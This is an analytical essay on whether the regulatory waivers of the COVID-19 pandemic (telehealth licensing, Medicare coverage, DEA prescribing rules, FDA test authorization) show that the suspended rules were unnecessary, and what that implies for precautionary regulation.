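# COVID-19 regulatory waivers as an argument against precautionary AI regulation

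## What the suspended rules were said to prove

In the spring of 2020, as COVID-19 spread through the United States, federal, state and local governments temporarily suspended or relaxed hundreds of their own rules, steps known as regulatory waivers. Regulators let doctors treat patients by video across state lines, let laboratories run virus tests without the usual approval, let distilleries make hand sanitizer, and in many states let hospitals add beds without first proving a need for them. Agencies have long had the power to waive rules, but they had seldom waived so many at once, and people soon cited the waivers as evidence in an older argument about the burdens of regulation.

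Adam Thierer, then a senior research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University in Virginia, was among those who took up that evidence. He writes mostly about new technology, and more recently about AI. His central idea, permissionless innovation, is that the law should allow new technologies unless someone shows them to be harmful, and should deal with problems as they appear. In Tews's interview *“Permissionless innovation” during COVID-19 and beyond* (2020), Thierer spoke of giving innovation "the benefit of the doubt" and proposed an "innovator's presumption", under which an agency would need a compelling case to stop something new. The opposing default is the precautionary principle, the view that government may restrict a new technology before anyone has proved harm, which puts the burden of proof on the innovator instead of the regulator.

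The waivers were relevant to this dispute because the useful things a rule prevents, such as a new clinic, are usually hard to see. Some of them become visible when a government lifts the rule and people immediately start doing what it had forbidden.

### The April 2020 brief

The fullest early statement of the argument was *A Fresh Start* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer 2020), a Mercatus policy brief published on 15 April 2020. Patrick McLaughlin and Matthew Mitchell are economists who were then Thierer's colleagues. The brief called the crisis a "stress test for American institutions". Its main claim was that suspending a rule is, in many cases, "tantamount to an admission by policymakers" that some policies meant to serve the public fail to do so. Its examples included certificate-of-need laws for hospitals and tariffs on medical gloves and gowns.

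The claim draws its force from the regulators' own actions. An industry has an obvious motive to call a rule useless, but an agency that suspends its own rule when public health matters most seems to be admitting, against its own interest, that the rule was unnecessary. Even in April 2020, though, the claim was hedged with "in many cases" and "some policies", and it did not extend to every suspended rule.

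McLaughlin and colleagues used the economics of politics to explain why the suspended rules, if they were so poor, had lasted until 2020. Many rules protect an organized group from competition, and that group fights for them while each member of the public loses so little that they hardly notice. Large hospital systems gain from certificate-of-need laws that keep rivals out, and physicians reliably oppose more independence for nurse practitioners. Agencies rarely review old rules, and they also have a stake in keeping them because their staff have spent years building expertise that loses its value if a rule is removed. The result is regulatory accumulation, the build-up of rules that nobody reviews or removes. RegData, a Mercatus project that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations, found about 400,000 such restrictions in 1970 and more than a million by 2020. A "must"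 that keeps a poison out of drinking water counts the same as one that protects a cartel, so the total suggests that some of the rules are probably bad but doesn't help identify them.

To find them, the authors proposed the Fresh Start Initiative. They took the design from the Base Realignment and Closure Commission, which Congress had used to shut military bases that experts thought obsolete and local interests kept open. That commission closed 350 bases over five rounds from 1988, largely because it spared politicians from having to vote against any single base. Fresh Start would work in much the same way:

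- Congress would authorize the White House budget office to appoint 12 to 24 independent academic experts, and would bar officials and companies with a direct interest in the suspended rules.
- The commission would spend three to six months listing every rule suspended during the pandemic and gathering the research on each.
- It would then send Congress one package of repeals and reforms, closed to amendment. The package would take effect automatically unless both houses passed, and the president signed, a resolution rejecting it.

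Thierer described a slightly milder process in the interview with Tews, with an inventory and a study followed by an up-or-down vote on the whole package. In the written version, the package would become law even if Congress did nothing.

The most consequential part of the plan covers the period before the commission reports. Ordinarily, a waiver lapses and the old rule returns automatically. Fresh Start would instead keep every suspended rule suspended until someone had "plausibly demonstrated" that restoring it would serve a legitimate public purpose. This reverses the burden of proof and applies permissionless innovation to existing rules. The proposal also leaned against restoring rules unchanged. The commission was to sort rules into those that could stay suspended for good and those that should continue with "significant modifications or an eventual sunset plan". A rule that had worked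 well before the pandemic and would work well after it had no obvious place in that scheme, although Congress would remain free to reinstate it.

### Bolder and more careful versions

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, put the point more bluntly in a campaign under the slogan #NeverNeeded. CEI's *Time to Permanently Sunset Waived #NeverNeeded Regulations* stated that a rule not needed in a crisis was "probably never needed at all". This principle judges a rule's value in ordinary times by whether it was needed in an emergency. An early statement of the campaign, RealClearMarkets' *An Effective Pandemic Response Would Be Deregulation* (2020), was more careful. It held that many of the rules were never needed, while the need for speed had outweighed whatever justification others once had. The slogan leaves out that second group, which is the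 harder one to judge. CEI's checklist, *How to Spot a #NeverNeeded Regulation*, was looser still. A rule probably qualified if it raised the cost of energy when people could least afford it, or if it made hiring harder. Those tests cover only a rule's burdens, and a great many worthwhile rules would fail them.

Idaho came closest to turning the idea into law. According to the Idaho Legislature's *COVID Executive Branch Actions Timeline*, the state suspended over 125 administrative rules on 23 March 2020. By June it had suspended more than 150. On 22 June Governor Brad Little signed an executive order, the Idaho Governor's Office's *Regulatory Relief to Support Economic Recovery* (2020). Under the order, if officials had thought a waiver necessary for public health and welfare, there was "a rebuttable presumption that the regulations are unnecessary or counterproductive" outside the emergency.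 The head of an agency that wanted to keep a rule had about a month to sign a letter naming the law that required it, or the "substantiated" health and safety problems that had arisen while the rule was suspended, along with any other justification.

The order sensibly left out one-time delays to deadlines and waivers that cost the state money, since some suspensions provide no evidence about the rule. Its standard of evidence is harder to defend. A rule against a rare or slow harm may show no ill effects over three months of suspension, and the agency would then have to rely on the catch-all clause. Admirers of the presumption also tend to overlook that it governed only what agencies had to propose, and that legislators still had a role. According to the Idaho Governor's Office's *Gov. Little cuts more red tape, preserves recent healthcare advances moving forward* (2020), agencies were to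 prepare permanent changes for the legislature to consider in January 2021.

The federal government went less far than Idaho, which had adopted a presumption. President Trump's order of 19 May 2020 only told agencies to work out which pandemic changes should become permanent. Ballotpedia's *Trump executive order targets regulations waived during pandemic for potential permanent repeal* (2020) quoted Russ Vought, the acting budget director, as saying that if a rule has to go in a crisis, "we should ask ourselves if it makes sense to keep at all". President Biden revoked Trump's order nine months later, in the White House's *Executive Order on the Revocation of Certain Presidential Actions* (2021).

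*A Fresh Start* (McLaughlin, Mitchell and Thierer, 2022), the longer version of the Mercatus brief, says that suspending a rule "does not automatically mean it was a bad rule". It calls the number of suspensions a "stark reminder" that rules can outlive their use. Much of the new material is about the accumulation of rules. The paper says that about 99 percent of new federal rules come out without reference to their costs and benefits, and it cites a model by Coffey and colleagues in which the growth of federal rules slowed the economy by about 0.8 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2012. If that estimate is right, it is a strong reason to review old rules in general, but it has little bearing on whether the particular rules that governments suspended in 2020 were bad ones. The proposal hardly changed. McLaughlin and colleagues kept the presumption that suspended rules should stay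 off the books pending review, and held up Idaho as a model.

Thierer had also been making an argument about people who did not wait for a waiver. His book *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* appeared in the spring of 2020, and in May he summarized how it applied to the pandemic in a column for The Hill, *The public gets innovative during the coronavirus pandemic*. Doctors in Boston who had run out of testing swabs got 3D printers to make more. Others turned breathing machines into ventilators before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized it. Thierer wrote that people who work around rules that no longer make sense "help force governments to become more adaptive and accountable".

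The column gives good examples of evasion but less evidence that evasion caused the waivers. It also fits poorly with the brief, because if an agency relaxes a rule because people are already ignoring it, the waiver may show only that the rule had become unenforceable. It is then weaker evidence that the agency thought the rule was wrong. Thierer added that many precautionary rules "still make sense, particularly in cases involving extreme risk", but the column offers no test for identifying those cases.

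### How many rules?

The argument relies partly on the number of rules waived, which is disputed. The highest counts come from Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group. An early version of its tally, *Updated List*, had 261 entries, combined federal, state and local waivers, and invited readers to send in more. The tally later reached 846. CEI's *The Fate of ‘Never Needed’ Regulations* cites more than 800 loosened rules, a figure that also covers all three levels of government.

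The Trump administration's figure of 600 counts only federal actions, and not all of them lifted rules. Most were deregulatory, but the rest included new regulations and guidance, according to Fox News' *President Trump signs executive order to cut regulations*. Brookings' *Emergency rulemaking in response to COVID-19* counted only the final rules that agencies issued from March through July 2020 by invoking the emergency to skip public comment, and found 85. At least 31 of them carried out the CARES Act, the main relief law, and one restricted exports of protective equipment rather than waiving a rule. The lowest number comes from inside the #NeverNeeded camp. In *Uncertain Regulatory Relief at an Uncertain Time*, published by CEI, Reinauer put the number of rules actually waived at fewer than 60 and complained that nobody knew the true total because many changes never appeared in the Federal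 Register, the government's official journal.

More recent official work has not settled the matter. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 55 major rules that agencies rushed out in response to COVID-19. But the report is about expedited rulemaking, and 30 of those rules set up a loan program for small businesses.

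The 'hundreds of suspended rules' claim is fair if it covers every kind of relief at every level of government, but exaggerated if it means suspended federal regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services alone listed 382 actions in *Regulatory Relief to Support Economic Recovery; Request for Information (RFI)* (2020), and they differ greatly in what they could show about whether a rule was needed. Some changed how patients got care. Others let researchers submit grant applications late during a lockdown, which doesn't show that deadlines are a mistake.

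### What a waiver is evidence of

Suspending a rule in an emergency does not by itself show that adopting it was a mistake. Suppose a rule has benefits worth 15 a year and costs 10, leaving society 5 better off. In an emergency, delay does far more harm, so the cost of obeying the rule rises to 40 while the benefit stays at 15. Keeping the rule would now lose 25 a year, so the government should suspend it. When the emergency ends, the cost falls back to 10, and the government should restore the rule because society loses 5 for every year without it.

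Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, published a general form of this objection five days after the Mercatus brief, though not in reply to it. In The Regulatory Review's *Obligation Alleviation During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2020), Coglianese argued that every regulation rests on assumptions about background conditions. When an emergency upsets those conditions, a rule that was sensible before "may no longer be sensible at all". Rules are also generalizations that fit some cases badly, which is why most American agencies have explicit powers to grant exceptions. On this view, waivers are an ordinary part of regulating. Coglianese did think the FDA had been disastrously slow to use its powers over virus tests, but that delay calls for quicker waivers, and the rule itself may be fine.

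The health department allowed for the same possibility in its request for comments, asking which changes had helped for a time but "would be detrimental if continued" after the emergency.

Sally Katzen, who under President Clinton ran the White House office that reviews regulations, made a related criticism on the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Deep Dive Episode 152*, a podcast recorded after the 2020 election. She argued that discussion of waivers focused on the costs of rules and left out the benefits lost when a rule is removed. She thought the pandemic had changed both, and she wanted each rule judged on its merits. She was inclined to keep the freedom to practice telemedicine across state lines, but she strongly opposed looser limits on truckers' driving hours. She said the trucking change had been under way since August 2019 and owed more to lobbying than to the virus.

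A waiver is still some evidence that a rule is bad, because officials probably find it easier to drop a rule they never thought much of. In another invented example, 300 of 1,000 rules are bad, and governments waive 60 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones. That makes 390 waived rules, 180 bad and 210 good. A waived rule has a 46 percent chance of being bad, compared with 30 percent for a rule picked at random, but it is still more likely good than bad. With these numbers, Idaho's presumption and the "probably" in #NeverNeeded would be wrong slightly more often than right. For a waived rule in this example to be more likely bad than good, governments would have to waive bad rules at more than 2.3 times the rate of good ones.

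None of the counts supplies that ratio. Many waivers were granted for reasons unrelated to a rule's quality, and these lower it. The R Street Institute's *Taking stock of COVID-19 deregulation* (2020), from the think tank that Thierer later joined, noted that some changes in enforcement reflected only what government could still manage during a pandemic. An agency might, for instance, stop inspections because its inspectors were at home, without having decided that inspections were unnecessary.

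The effects of suspending a rule are better evidence than the decision to suspend it, but there is little record of those effects. GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that 23 of 24 major federal agencies had used some kind of regulatory flexibility, a broad term covering waivers and lighter enforcement, among other measures. It also found that only 15 of the 24 had finished assessing at least one of their flexibilities.

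The Mercatus proposal answers most of this. It calls for a review of the suspended rules, with research and experience gathered on each, rather than automatic repeal. Katzen also wanted a review, as did Karen Harned of the National Federation of Independent Business, who spoke for small firms on the same podcast. The remaining dispute is over whether the rules should stay suspended until the review is done and who has to make the case. McLaughlin and colleagues did not change their position on either point in 2022.

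Leaving waived rules suspended by default can be defended, but only on assumptions about the stakes. If each of the 210 good rules among the 390 waived is worth 5 a year, as in the first example, suspending them all forfeits 1,050 a year in benefits. That is worthwhile only if the 180 bad rules would otherwise do more than 1,050 of net harm a year, or about 5.8 each. Over a six-month study, the harm from wrongly suspending or wrongly keeping rules is small. It could be large if rules stay off indefinitely because nobody defends them, and if even a few of the good rules guard against a catastrophe, the default becomes much harder to justify. Thierer accepts this last point by making an exception for extreme risk.

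Many waivers depended on emergency declarations, so the old rules returned automatically when those declarations ended, often with little debate. Looking back in 2025, CEI was still calling for a commission to review regulations, modeled on the one used to close military bases, and noted that nobody had compiled a full count of which rules had returned. Waivers for takeaway alcohol lasted best. Legislatures had often passed them separately, with their own expiry dates, and by mid-2024 restaurants in 29 states were permanently allowed to sell cocktails to go.

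## Telehealth and medical licensing

Defenders of the Mercatus argument rely on telehealth more than on any other case. State and federal officials lifted most limits on it within a few months, and patients immediately began using it. Some limits have since returned, the federal government is replacing one with a milder rule, and Medicare's limits are still suspended nearly seven years later.

### What the rules required, and who lifted them

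An American doctor generally needs a license from the state where the patient is, even if they meet only by video. Boden and Sandefur (2022), in *COVID-Era Healthcare Solutions for the Post-COVID World*, call this a needless barrier, since patients may travel freely to a doctor in another state. In 2015, 36 states and the District of Columbia also required a face-to-face encounter before any prescription, according to McLaughlin and colleagues.

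Federal law had a similar requirement for controlled drugs such as opioids and stimulants. The Drug Enforcement Administration's rule *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026) gives the history. Congress passed the Ryan Haight Act in 2008 and named it after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of the painkiller Vicodin. A doctor who had never examined Haight had prescribed the drug, and an online pharmacy had supplied it.

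Before the pandemic, Medicare, the federal insurance program for people 65 and older and some disabled people, paid for very little telehealth. According to KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026), patients generally had to live in a rural area and travel to an approved clinic to take the call. Calls had to include video, and the provider had to have treated the patient within the previous three years.

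Other rules governed who could provide care and where. When the pandemic began, only 23 states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) evaluate and treat patients without a physician's approval. In 28 states, hospitals had to show that acute beds were needed before adding them.

No single authority could suspend all of these rules. Governors, mostly by executive order, and medical boards had waived the license rules in every state by July 2020, according to *Telehealth Policy Determinants during the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2025), by Koumpias and a co-author. The secretary of health and human services waived the Medicare limits in March 2020, under emergency powers that Congress had just widened. The department also agreed to pay doctors in federal programs for telehealth in states where they held no license, but McLaughlin and colleagues note that in many places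 state law kept the offer from having any effect. Maryland let all health professionals work beyond their usual scope of practice, and eight other states moved to loosen their scope-of-practice rules. At least 24 states eased their certificate-of-need laws.

The DEA relied on the Ryan Haight Act itself, which lists seven kinds of telemedicine that need no prior in-person visit, including one for a public health emergency. Congress had written that exception in advance, which fits Coglianese's view of waivers as an ordinary part of regulating.

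### How much people used it

Saharkhiz, Rao and colleagues (2024) report in *Telehealth Expansion and Medicare Beneficiaries’ Care Quality and Access* that telehealth visits in traditional Medicare rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020. Patients were avoiding waiting rooms in 2020, so the increase reflects the virus as much as the end of the old rules.

Later use is better evidence, because patients were again free to see a doctor in person. KFF reports that 46.7 percent of eligible patients used telehealth at least once in the second quarter of 2020, and that 12.5 percent did in the same quarter of 2025. KFF calls the 2025 figure nearly double the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline is the first quarter of 2020, which includes the first weeks of the waivers. Use in 2019 was much lower. There were 840,000 visits that year among more than 30 million people, so fewer than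 3 percent of them used telehealth, even if no patient had more than one visit.

The old rules had limited Medicare telehealth mostly to rural patients, yet in 2024, 26 percent of urban patients used it, compared with 19 percent of rural patients. KFF suggests that poor internet access in rural areas partly explains the gap. Use was also high among people with long-term disabilities or kidney failure, and among those who qualify for Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. This is the kind of hidden loss Thierer means, because before 2020 nobody could have counted the disabled patients in cities who would have chosen a video visit.

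### Quality, cost and fraud

It is harder to establish whether the extra telehealth benefited patients. Every state waived its license rules at about the same time and Medicare changed its rules nationwide, so researchers have no group of states that kept the old system. They have instead compared places with high telehealth use to places with low use, before and after 2020. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes fixed differences between places, but it works only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the extra telehealth.

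Saharkhiz and colleagues ranked 3,436 local hospital areas, with about 30 million Medicare patients, by their telehealth use in late 2021, and measured changes since late 2019. Compared with the lowest third, the highest third gained 0.30 clinician visits per patient per half-year, or about 2.7 percent. Costs rose by an extra $165 per patient, or 2.5 percent. Worryingly, hospital stays that good outpatient care can often prevent fell everywhere but fell less in the highest third. Those areas had 1.63 more such stays per 1,000 patients than if they had matched the decline in the lowest third, a difference of about 7 percent of their earlier rate.

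The two groups of areas were very different. On average, 77 percent of patients in the high-telehealth areas lived in cities, compared with 24 percent in the low-telehealth areas. Before the researchers adjusted for such differences, the gap in cost was $30 and not statistically significant. They also measured telehealth use in the same months as the outcomes, so some places may have used more of it because their patients were sicker. The hospital result looks more reliable because the adjustments barely changed it and an earlier study of privately insured patients in Michigan had found a similar pattern.

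Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, followed 3.04 million insured adults until October 2023. Telehealth made up 41 percent of visits in 2020 in the regions that adopted it fastest, compared with 2.5 percent in the slowest. In the later years, visits in the fast regions were 2.4 percent lower than expected and spending was 0.5 percent lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

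Mafi and colleagues read their data generously when they say that this eases concerns about large spending increases. The 95 percent confidence interval for spending runs from 13 percent lower to 14 percent higher. The 2.5 percent rise in the earlier study falls within that range, so the two results on cost don't conflict. Mafi and colleagues also had to exclude mental health from their visit counts because trends there had already diverged before the pandemic, even though mental health providers deliver a large share of their care by telehealth.

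Neither study found anything like a collapse in the quality of care. But a limit that saved 2.5 percent of costs and prevented some hospital stays would have had benefits to weigh against the visits it blocked.

The Medicare limits are an odd example of red tape because they restricted what public money would pay for, and lifting them expanded a public program. CEI, which otherwise wants to remove barriers to telehealth, accepts that Medicare should be prudent about paying for telehealth whose value may be unproven.

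The evidence on telehealth fraud is mostly reassuring so far. The health department's inspector general found that 0.2 percent of the providers who billed Medicare for telehealth in the first year of the pandemic had excessive billing patterns that posed a high risk to the program, according to KFF. But a first-year check can't detect schemes that developed later, and state and federal agencies have sued several telehealth companies over false claims. MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, wants the program to scrutinize clinicians who bill for unusually large amounts of telehealth and to require an in-person visit before it pays for expensive tests or equipment. Saharkhiz and colleagues provide some support for the in-person requirement, having found that spending on medical equipment rose 6 percent more in the high-telehealth areas.

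### Certificates of need and nurse practitioners

The boldest claim in the 2022 Mercatus paper by McLaughlin and colleagues is that research found higher mortality in states with certificate-of-need laws and lower mortality in states that eased them. Their only source is a July 2020 working paper by Ghosh, Roy Choudhury and Plemmons.

A paper finished that early could cover only the first months of the pandemic, when a state's death rate depended heavily on when the virus arrived. The states that eased their laws chose to do so, and they may have differed from the others in how full their hospitals were or how strictly they locked down. A comparison of a few dozen states over so short a period can't fully rule out such differences. An emergency suspension also doesn't test the main objection to these laws, that they keep new competitors out, because an existing hospital can set up extra beds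 in days but nobody builds a rival hospital because of a waiver that might end in three months.

The better evidence against the laws predates the pandemic. Boden and Sandefur recount that Congress pressed states to adopt them in 1974 to hold down costs, then stopped in the 1980s after evidence that they were not working. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department have since said that the laws do not contain costs. This case would be just as strong if no state had suspended its law in 2020. The case for giving nurse practitioners more independence doesn't depend on the pandemic either. McLaughlin and colleagues rely on earlier research suggesting that it widens access without endangering patients.

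### Controlled drugs

The in-person rule for controlled drugs is the hardest of these rules to dismiss as protection for established doctors, because Congress passed it after a death. Waiving it risked similar harm. In 2024 the Justice Department charged executives of Done, a company that sold treatment for attention deficit disorder by subscription, with illegally distributing the stimulant Adderall through its online service. Prosecutors could bring the case because the waiver had lifted only the requirement for an in-person visit, and a prescription still had to serve a legitimate medical purpose.

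But some patients depend on a steady supply of controlled drugs, including people who take buprenorphine for opioid addiction. They might give up treatment if they had to visit a clinic.

The DEA extended its waiver four times and published a permanent replacement on 2 December 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027. Clinicians who obtain a special registration will be able to prescribe controlled drugs without a prior in-person visit (DEA, 2026). Only specialists such as psychiatrists and hospice doctors may use this route for Schedule II drugs, which include stimulants and the stronger opioids. Patients will still be able to get addiction medicines such as buprenorphine after an audio-only call.

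In return, clinicians must keep extra records, check the prescription databases of several states and, with some exceptions, hold a DEA registration for each state where they treat patients. The temporary authority continues until 15 August 2027 to allow time for the change.

The draft rule was stricter and drew 6,475 comments. The DEA dropped a nationwide database check as impracticable. Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026) lists two other proposals that were dropped: clinicians would have had to be in the same state as the patient, and telehealth would have had to account for less than half of their Schedule II prescriptions. Vaidya's *DEA finalizes telehealth prescribing framework for controlled substances* (2026) reports that telehealth lobbyists say some of the remaining terms could still curb access.

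This outcome doesn't fit the #NeverNeeded slogan. The DEA has conceded that the in-person rule was too broad, but it has replaced it with other safeguards and evidently still thinks the danger is real. The history does support the Mercatus complaint about agencies that never revisit old rules. The 2008 act itself provided for a special registration, but the agency took 18 years to create one. It would probably have taken longer if patients hadn't come to rely on the waiver.

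### How the other waivers ended

Most of the license waivers have ended. CEI, citing a telehealth advocacy group, reports that 42 states and the District of Columbia had ended the emergency declarations containing them by 2022. Because the law depends on where the patient is during the call, some patients then began driving across a state line to take video calls in parking lots, while those who lived too far from the border lost their out-of-state doctors.

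Forty states now belong to a compact that speeds up licensing, but each state still issues its own license and many charge high fees. Doctors quoted by CEI put the cost of licenses in all 50 states at about $90,000. Arizona went further in 2021 and permanently allowed providers licensed elsewhere to offer telehealth in the state just by registering. Boden and Sandefur call it the first law of its kind.

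Medicare's telehealth waivers have survived, but coverage of many services has lapsed twice. The first lapse began on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress restored coverage retroactively in November. The second began on 30 January 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*, and Congress again restored coverage retroactively. Most of the waivers now run until 31 December 2027. Telehealth for mental health care is permanent, but a bill to make other key changes permanent has not been scheduled for a vote.

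Mercatus's interest-group theory would attribute the return of the license rules to the influence of in-state doctors, who gain when outsiders need a second license. CEI puts more weight on the automatic end of the emergency orders. The Koumpias study, which tracked every state monthly to the end of 2022, modestly supports CEI's view. States with more nursing home deaths were more likely to keep their waivers, as one would expect if officials were responding to the emergency. States with certificate-of-need laws, a rough sign of powerful incumbents, had 14 percent lower odds of keeping a waiver. The confidence interval for that estimate includes no difference, although the study's abstract presents it as a finding.

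The automatic ending of the license waivers probably explains when the old rules came back, and organized interests may help to explain why so many legislatures left those rules in place. Medicare's telehealth waivers also began under an emergency declaration, yet Congress kept renewing them after the emergency ended in May 2023. Many providers support the Medicare waivers, under which they are paid, whereas a license waiver exposes local doctors to competition. Because the old license rules returned automatically, their defenders only had to keep legislators from acting.

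The license waivers also removed one requirement and left most of the others in place. A doctor who treated patients across a state line still held a license at home and could lose it for misconduct. Patients could still sue for malpractice, although many states limited providers' liability for some care during the emergency. In *Toward a Broader Telehealth Licensing Scheme*, Khan proposes a similar permanent system, in which one state's license would be valid for telehealth everywhere and any state could discipline or exclude a provider who harmed its patients. The experience of 2020 is good evidence for dropping a second approval in this way for people who already have a first. It isn't evidence about dropping the first approval, because the waivers never covered people who held no license anywhere.

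## Virus tests, hand sanitizer and pollution monitoring

The license waivers left a doctor's first license in place, but the FDA went further with virus tests. In February 2020 it was holding back tests that capable laboratories wanted to run, and by mid-March it was letting companies sell a different kind of test that no regulator had examined.

### The missing tests of February 2020

Nobody had a test for the new virus when the pandemic began, and a company ordinarily can't sell a medical test in the United States until the FDA approves or clears it. Emergency use authorization is a faster route. The secretary of health and human services must first declare that an emergency justifies it, which happened for COVID-19 tests on 4 February 2020. The FDA may then authorize an unapproved product on four conditions:

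- The disease is serious or life-threatening.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
- It is reasonable to believe that its benefits outweigh its risks.
- No adequate, approved alternative is available.

Full approval requires much more evidence than emergency authorization. According to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022), a manufacturer's request for emergency authorization is 100 to 200 pages long, and a request for full approval is about 2,000.

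The emergency process made things easier for companies that sell test kits but harder for hospital and university laboratories, which devise tests for their own use. *Innovation Law and COVID-19* (2023), a chapter in a collection on law and the pandemic, notes that these laboratories usually faced less review than the emergency process required. The obstacle they met in February came with the emergency, so its removal is weak evidence about the rules that apply in ordinary times.

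The first authorized test came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. The FDA authorized it a day after receiving the complete request, and the CDC sent kits to 115 laboratories. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported trouble with one of the kit's four components, and two days later the number was 26. The FDA was slow to learn of the shortage, according to *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), by the HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog. FDA officials assumed that dozens of public laboratories were using the kit until the CDC told them on 21 February that only seven were.

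An FDA official who inspected the CDC's laboratories blamed contamination during manufacturing. The CDC's own investigation later also found flaws in the test's design, according to Medical Xpress' *CDC internal investigation probes first batch of COVID-19 tests* (2021). On 26 February the FDA let laboratories skip the faulty component. Three days later it let qualified laboratories use their own tests as soon as they had validated them and notified the agency, and gave them 15 business days to apply for authorization.

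McLaughlin and colleagues wrote that the FDA's errors had contributed to a delay in testing of "six critical weeks", a figure they took from a timeline in The Dispatch. Nearly six weeks passed between the first confirmed American case, on 20 January, and the change of policy on 29 February. But the authorization requirement could hold back hospital and university laboratories only from 4 February, 25 days before the policy changed. Many would have lost some of those days anyway because they had no patient samples to check their tests against. Of 226 developers who told the inspector general's office about their search for such material, 77 percent said the search was at least somewhat challenging.

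Some laboratories were ready, though. Within a week of the new policy, seven had notified the FDA that they would begin testing. The total reached 65 by late March and 245 by 11 May.

*Innovation Law and COVID-19* attributes the gap in virus testing to poor coordination among three agencies. The CDC shipped a faulty test kit and then temporarily kept out an FDA official who wanted to help, reportedly because of a scheduling misunderstanding. The FDA demanded more evidence from the laboratories that could have filled the gap. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which certifies clinical laboratories, shut out many academic laboratories that had the skill to run tests but no certificate. The health secretary, who oversaw all three agencies, reportedly took weeks to approve fallback plans.

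Alex Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University and a harsh critic of the FDA, blames the CDC more for failures during the pandemic. He has long argued that people who die waiting for a slow regulator fill an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can identify them. But in the Niskanen Center's *Lessons from the pandemic* (2022), he said that the CDC was where the "major, major failures occurred", partly because it gave private testing companies no samples and no help.

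The two accounts are compatible. Because other laboratories needed permission, the country had only one authorized test until 29 February, and when that test failed there was no substitute. The permission requirement and the faulty kit would each have mattered much less without the other. McLaughlin and colleagues have a good case that the FDA should have acted soon after the first reports of trouble on 10 February. Their argument supports a quicker waiver, which is also how Coglianese saw it.

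Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, the FDA officials responsible for tests, defended the process in *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020), writing that it had put tests into use within weeks, while the ordinary route takes several months to over a year. The comparison is fair for kit manufacturers, but hospital laboratories had not usually taken the ordinary route.

The faster policy also let in flawed tests. Of the first seven laboratories to use it, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later found such problems in 82 of 125 applications for laboratory-made tests. A test with weak validation may still be accurate, and the HHS Office of Inspector General considers the effect on public health unclear. A flawed test may also be better than none when there is almost no testing, but this defense weakened as authorized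 tests became plentiful. In September 2021, when 412 tests had authorization, laboratories could still use 370 others whose applications the FDA had not reviewed. GAO found that the FDA had no policy on when to begin or end such leniency.

The FDA made a similar offer to commercial manufacturers on 16 March, but few took it up. One said insurers would not pay for its test without authorization, which also brought some protection from lawsuits.

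Tabarrok also faulted the FDA for keeping home tests scarce, saying Europe had approved 40 tests before the United States had approved two or three. Broughel (2022), a Mercatus researcher, called the agency's stance on rapid tests a "precautionary decision" that was still hampering the response to the omicron variant. This complaint is probably stronger than the one about February, because the FDA could already see how such tests were working elsewhere.

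### Antibody tests without review

An antibody test checks blood for signs of a past infection. It can't diagnose a current one, and the FDA expected it to be useful mainly in research. On 16 March 2020 the FDA therefore let companies sell antibody tests without ever applying for authorization. Companies had to validate the tests themselves, notify the FDA and disclose that the agency had not reviewed them. Only laboratories certified for complex work were supposed to use the tests.

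By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on sale. The FDA had authorized only 12 by 4 May, according to Shah and Shuren in *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, and some companies were falsely claiming its approval. West, Kobokovich and colleagues (2021) report in *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* that some sellers had marketed scar lotion and "male enhancement powder". The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests, mistakenly believing they would help diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity (the share of uninfected people who correctly test negative) of 97 percent, but the true figure was close to 20 percent.

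Many of the products were good. *Evaluation of serological lateral flow assays for severe acute respiratory syndrome coronavirus-2* compared 20 rapid tests available in April 2020, using 56 samples from infected people and 56 from before the pandemic. Specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, was at least 92.6 percent, and 15 of the tests produced no false positives. Sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, ranged from 33.9 to 94.6 percent. Dimech, Curley and colleagues (2023) found a wider range of specificity, from 56 to 100 percent, in *Comprehensive, Comparative Evaluation of 35 Manual SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assays*. Some certified laboratories checked a test before adopting it, but other buyers had little information beyond the seller's own figures.

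When few people have had a disease, even a test with a low error rate can produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 have been infected. A test with 90 percent sensitivity and 95 percent specificity correctly identifies 45 of them and wrongly flags about 48 of the other 950, so a positive result is slightly more likely to be false than true. At 56 percent specificity, the number of false positives rises to 418. In the spring of 2020, many people wanted a positive result because they thought it meant they could stop keeping their distance.

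A test with those first two figures would have barely met the minimum that the FDA set on 4 May 2020. The agency also gave manufacturers 10 business days to apply for authorization or stop distributing their tests. By then the National Cancer Institute had begun testing the products independently. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The agency eventually removed 225 tests from its website, sent 15 warning letters and put 88 companies on import alerts, according to MedTech Dive.

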